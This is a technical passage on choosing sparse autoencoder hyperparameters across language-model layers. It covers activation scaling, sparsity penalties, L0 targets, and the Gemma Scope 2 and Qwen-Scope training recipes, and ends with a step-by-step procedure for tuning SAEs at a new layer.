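Suppose the activations at one layer are c times as large as at another but otherwise identical. An SAE trained on the smaller activations would work equally well on the larger ones if its biases and thresholds were c times as large. Its weights could stay the same, and every latent's value would grow by c. The terms of the loss grow at different rates, though:

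```
squared error   ‖x − x̂‖²             grows by c²
L1 penalty      λ Σ f_i               grows by c
L0 penalty      λ · (number active)   does not change
```

When activations grow by a factor of c, the sparsity coefficient λ must grow by a factor of c with an L1 penalty, or c² with an L0 penalty, to keep the same balance between reconstruction error and sparsity. If activations are ten times as large, an unchanged coefficient is ten times too small for L1 and 100 times too small for L0, so too many latents stay active.

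In JumpReLU SAEs, the bandwidth, which is the width of the window in which a latent's value affects its threshold, must also scale by a factor of c. If the bandwidth stays the same while the activations grow, fewer values fall inside the window, and the estimated gradient for the threshold becomes noisier. If the activations shrink instead, the window includes values far from the threshold, which biases the estimate.

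TopK has no λ and selects the same latents at any scale, but scale can still affect its training, because the bias takes longer to learn a larger offset.

McDougall and colleagues divide the activations at each site by one fixed number so that their mean squared length is 1, as Lieberum and colleagues did. McDougall and colleagues say this helps settings transfer between layers and sites. After training, they multiply the scale back into the SAE's parameters so users can apply it to raw activations.

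They needed a similar correction when they fine-tuned some SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. Preserving predictions adds a loss in different units, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. They multiplied this loss by the current ratio of the reconstruction error to the divergence. If the error is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.05, the multiplier is 4 and the two terms are equal. A researcher can then choose the relative weight of the two terms once and use it at every layer.

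Dividing the activations by one number equalises only their overall size. It doesn't change the offset ratio γ, PC1's share of the variance or the number of active features. It also doesn't equalise the size of the part that most latents have to reconstruct, because the mean and any massive activations count towards the total.

In Pythia-160M, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 10% of the variance at layer 0 and 93% at layer 3. If both layers were scaled to a total variance of 1, the variance outside PC1 would be 0.90 at layer 0 and 0.07 at layer 3. An L0 coefficient tuned on layer 0 would then be about 13 times too strong for the variance outside PC1 at layer 3.

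### Setting L0 instead of λ

The same λ can give very different L0s at two layers, even if they have the same total variance and no dominant direction. Suppose each activation at layer A is a sum of 20 perpendicular features, each with a squared strength of 0.05, and each activation at layer B is a sum of 200 perpendicular features, each with a squared strength of 0.005. The squared length is 1 at both layers. With an L0 penalty, a latent is worth keeping when its squared value exceeds λ. At λ = 0.01, an SAE with a latent for every feature would keep all 20 at layer A and none at layer B.

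Real layers differ less sharply, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues got L0s from 27 to 110 across the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B with the same sparsity coefficient. TopK SAEs avoid this variation by fixing the number of active latents. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, *SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that adjusts the coefficient during training until the SAE reaches the desired L0.

Gemma Scope 2 builds the target into the loss, through the penalty already shown alongside its treatment of dense latents. With L for the number of active latents and L* for the target:

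```
penalty = λ (2 / L*) (L − L*)²

slope of the penalty with respect to L = 4λ (L − L*) / L*
```

An ordinary L0 penalty has a slope of λ everywhere, while this penalty's slope is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it. McDougall and colleagues chose the factor 2/L* so that the two slopes would roughly match at twice the target. In the formula as printed, this penalty is four times as steep as the ordinary one at that point, and the slopes match at 1.25 times the target. Either way, for a given λ, the slope depends only on the ratio of L to L*, so the same λ can serve targets of 10 and 150.

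Training doesn't have to end exactly at the target. It settles where one more active latent lowers the squared error by as much as it raises the penalty. If v is that reduction in error, then:

```
L = L* (1 + v / 4λ)
```

For a target of 100, L0 ends at 110 if v is 0.4λ and at 150 if v is 2λ. Layers where additional latents help more therefore end further above the target, unless λ is large. Below the target, adding active latents lowers the penalty even if it doesn't reduce the error, so a layer that needs only 50 active latents would still end up with 100.

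McDougall and colleagues write the penalty for a single activation. Applied to each activation separately, it also discourages L0 from varying between tokens, because the average of (L − L*)² equals the squared gap between the average L0 and the target L*, plus the variance of L0. Applying the penalty to the average L0 of a batch would not discourage this variation.

Another option is to choose the sparsity that gives a target reconstruction error. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same learning rate, tuned on a one-layer model, for both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, but chooses the sparsity separately for each model to bring explained variance as close as possible to 90%. This is more careful than copying λ, but 90% is a very different standard in the two models because of the first principal component (PC1).

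On the short texts that Delisle and Tan used, the first principal component (PC1) carried 93% of the variance at the middle layer of Pythia-160M, so an SAE could explain more than 90% of the variance by reconstructing PC1 alone. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, PC1 carried 78%. An SAE that fully reconstructed PC1 and explained 90% of the total variance at that layer would leave about 46% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

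### Whether a layer has a correct L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features that are really active. At any other L0, they argue, an SAE mixes several features in one latent. Other papers usually present L0 as a free choice that trades lower error against sparser explanations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smaller toy model has five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, A, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on some of A's direction. In a version where A tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents took on a negative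 amount of A's direction.

This resembles the feature hedging that occurs in narrow dictionaries, except that here every feature has its own latent, but too few latents can fire on each input. A two-feature example in the paper shows why training favors the mixture. Both features have length 1, and only one latent may fire on each input. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%.

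| Direction of the active latent | Error on feature 1 alone | Error on both features | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Feature 1 and feature 2 mixed 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The paper proves that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum for a TopK SAE if some inputs contain more than k features. This can happen even when k equals the average number of active features, because some tokens have more than the average. The proof assumes tied weights and no biases, and it implies that even independent features should mix. Uncorrelated features did not mix in the experiments, possibly because those SAEs had biases, which can supply the average amount of a feature that the SAE leaves out.

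A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, while at 18 many latents were still correct. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. On a plot of error against L0, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the mixed one.

Starting with too low an L0 also caused lasting errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, whereas the SAE learned the right features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11. Llama Scope's schedule lowers k from 4,096 to 50, which is at least the safer direction.

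### A test for L0 and what it found in language models

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. They train SAEs with different L0s and, for each one, calculate the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If two otherwise perpendicular latents both contain 0.2 of the same unwanted feature, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.04. In the toy models, the average was lowest at the true L0.

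The test works only within one layer and width. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average similarity of about 0.017, and that average is higher in fewer dimensions. A lower value in a larger model therefore doesn't mean its SAE has a better L0.

They applied the test to BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, which is too low by this measure.

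These results are stronger evidence that commonly used L0s are too low than that the best L0 differs between layers, because the best L0 was roughly the same across two models and several layers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only a few layers because each one requires training a series of SAEs, and they see no reason to expect meaningfully different behaviour at others.

Two observations suggest that the best sparsity varies with depth. Latents for first letters worked best at a higher L0 in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. McDougall and colleagues also report that when one dictionary covers many layers and can divide its active latents among them, the number per layer rises through the network and drops near the end. They give no figures, and the pattern may not carry over exactly to separate SAEs because a latent in a shared dictionary can serve several layers.

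The test is also imprecise. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, similarity was nearly flat across a wide range of L0s above 200, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the test mainly to rule out L0s that are clearly too low. At layer 12, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single L0 that suits every latent. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better at high L0.

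In toy experiments, JumpReLU SAEs stayed near the true L0 over a wide range of λ. If that happened in language models, using the same λ for every layer might suit each layer better than using the same L0. So far, the evidence comes only from synthetic data and one version of JumpReLU training.

The best L0 also depends on what the SAE is used for. Karvonen and colleagues found that a higher L0 made latents harder to interpret. They suggested an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, although 200 was best for probing.

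### Width changes the other settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the toy model with 50 features. The best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. *SynthSAEBench* reports a similar result on a larger scale, where an average of 34 features are active on each input but an L0 of 25 worked well for most SAEs with a quarter as many latents as features. A researcher who widens an SAE may therefore need to raise its L0 as well as adjust the learning rate and the number of training tokens.

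How much an SAE benefits from extra width depends on the layer. Zaher and colleagues measured effective exponents at three layers of Gemma 2 2B. These exponents imply that reducing the error by 20% takes about 2.6 times as many latents at one layer and 6.4 times as many at another. Their curvature regression, which carried over between the two Gemma 2 models, may help researchers choose which layers to train wide SAEs on.

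### One recipe on five sizes of Gemma 3

Gemma Scope 2 is a large test of how much of an SAE training recipe can stay fixed across layers and models. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer and all three sites of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They used a learning rate of 0.00007, a bandwidth of 0.001 and a batch size of 4,096 in every run. They raised λ from zero over the first 50,000 steps, so training began with little pressure towards a low L0.

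| Layers | Widths | L0 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 16k and 256k | 10 and 100 |
| Four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth | 16k, 64k, 256k and, for the residual stream only, 1m | 10, 50 and 150 |

The same SAE width gives a smaller expansion factor on a model with a wider residual stream. An SAE with 16,384 latents has an expansion factor of 25.6 on the smallest model, whose residual stream has 640 dimensions, but 3.0 on the largest, which has 5,376. The learning rate stayed the same from the narrowest to the widest SAEs, although under Gao and colleagues' rule, the highest workable rate would fall by a factor of eight over that range.

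McDougall and colleagues evaluated the SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens. Residual-stream SAEs again had the highest delta loss, while FVU was roughly the same across the three sites. They say their plots of error against L0 cover the middle of each model, but the caption lists only the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B. In those plots, increasing L0 or width improved reconstruction and had little effect on how interpretable the latents were.

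The second result differs from what Karvonen and colleagues found, possibly because of the training recipe. Gemma Scope 2's training penalises dense latents, which are the hardest to interpret and could otherwise become more common as L0 rises. Even with this penalty, latents that fired more often were slightly harder to interpret at four layers of Gemma 3 1B.

The comparison across model sizes and layers shows how often latents fire, and most fire rarely in every case. This is reassuring about training, but the L0 target and the penalty on dense latents both act directly on firing rates, so similar distributions don't mean that the layers are reconstructed equally well. The paper gives almost no figures by layer or size that would show whether they are.

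Gemma Scope 2 shows that one learning rate and one bandwidth can produce usable SAEs on models of very different sizes, if the activations have a common scale. Showing that these values are best everywhere would require varying them at several layers.

McDougall and colleagues let the user choose L0 and width. In their model card for the 4B model, they recommend 64k or 256k latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes, but note that the best choice may depend on the task. This L0 range is well below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for probing on Gemma 2 2B.

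### Fixed k on Qwen3 and Qwen3.5

For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of seven models, with k = 50 or k = 100. They used AuxK with a weight of 1/32, as Gao and colleagues did, and report that almost all of the SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead latents. In describing the training, they don't give counts or identify the exceptions.

Even with this uniform recipe, the Qwen Team had to filter out extreme activations, which appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

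For the five dense models, researchers can compare k = 50 with k = 100 at the same width. For the two mixture-of-experts models, width and k change together, from about 32,000 latents with k = 50 to about 128,000 with k = 100. If the wider SAE is better, the cause could be its width, its higher k, or both.

Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, allow a cleaner comparison. Both have 2,048 dimensions and SAEs with about 32,000 latents and k = 50. Measuring these SAEs' error outside PC1 would show how the same setting performs on two very different networks.

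The Qwen Team built a toxicity classifier at each layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each layer, they compared 2,000 toxic texts with 2,000 harmless ones and selected up to ten latents that fired much more often on the toxic ones. They labelled a new text toxic if any selected latent fired on it. On English text, the best F1 score was above 0.90 in both models, and the strongest results came from a narrow band of middle-to-late layers.

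So SAEs with the same k and width aren't equally useful for this task at every layer. As with sparse probing, though, the cause may be the language model rather than the SAEs.

Two SAE suites cover the Qwen family, but they differ in too many ways to show how much the training recipe matters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with JumpReLU SAEs trained on public web text, while *Qwen-Scope* covers mostly base models with TopK SAEs trained on the Qwen Team's own pretraining data. Any difference between the two suites could come from the activation function, the text or the instruction tuning.

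Smaller projects often keep even more settings fixed. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B with a library's default settings and k = 192, without tuning for either model. The smaller model's SAE had 32 latents per dimension, while the larger model's had about 10. Differences between those SAEs would be weak evidence of differences between the models.

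### A procedure for a new layer

The steps below combine these findings. Researchers have tested most of them separately, usually on a few layers, but not the whole sequence.

1. **Fix the text.** Choose the kind of text, its length and the special tokens to leave out, and keep these the same for every layer. Note which tokens have extreme norms.

2. **Measure the activations before training.** About 100,000 activations should be enough for the average squared length, the mean, γ and PC1's share of the variance. Suppose the average squared length is 10,000, of which the mean accounts for 6,000, PC1 for 3,000 and everything else for 1,000. Dividing by 100 gives an average squared length of 1, but everything else contributes only 0.1 of it.

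3. **Centre and scale.** Start the bias at the mean, or at the geometric median if a few tokens distort the mean. If PC1 is dominant, consider reconstructing it separately. In the example, dividing what is left by about 32 gives it an average squared length of 1. A λ from another layer prepared in the same way is then a reasonable starting point.

4. **Sweep L0 at one moderate width.** Values of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 cover most of the range in the literature. Start each run with a higher L0 and lower it. For each SAE, record the dead and dense latents, the error outside PC1, the delta loss and the average similarity between decoder directions.

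5. **Rule out L0s that are too low, then choose by purpose.** If the five similarities were 0.035, 0.027, 0.021, 0.018 and 0.018, the first two L0s would look too low and 100 would be doubtful. Labelled concepts can help decide among the rest. If interpretability matters more than probing, it may justify the lower end.

6. **Try a wider SAE.** For four times as many latents, Gao and colleagues' rules suggest halving the learning rate and using about 2.4 times as many tokens. Test the chosen L0 again, along with a higher one. If the error at the same L0 falls from 0.25 to 0.22, the effective exponent is 0.09, and another fourfold increase would lower it to about 0.19 at best. A floor would make the gain smaller.

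7. **Repeat at a few depths.** An early, a middle, a late and the last layer are a sensible minimum. Settings for the layers between them can be interpolated and then checked on one or two, since performance varies smoothly through most of the network. The last layer needs its own sweep because it often behaves differently.

Training one SAE for several values of k could reduce the compute needed for step 4. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy* (2025) describes an SAE trained this way for values of k up to 128. When researchers varied L0 after training, it reconstructed activations at least as well as separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 up to 128. But its loss also rewards good reconstruction at a very low L0, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the most mixing, so it is safer for estimating the error curve than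 for choosing the final dictionary.

Several settings can usually stay the same between layers:

| Setting | Can it stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Optimiser, batch size and initial weights | Usually, though attention outputs may need weights that start in the active subspace |
| Learning rate | At a fixed width, once the activations have a common scale |
| JumpReLU bandwidth | Once the activations have a common scale |
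| λ in an ordinary L1 or L0 penalty | Only as a starting point |
| k or target L0 | Only after a check at several depths |
| Width | If compute or comparability matters more than equal error |
| Bias at the start, and the PC1 direction | No, they come from each layer's own activations |

The procedure tests five values of L0 at the first width and two at the wider one, so it takes seven runs per layer. Four layers of Gemma 2 2B would take 28 runs, and all 26 layers would take 182.
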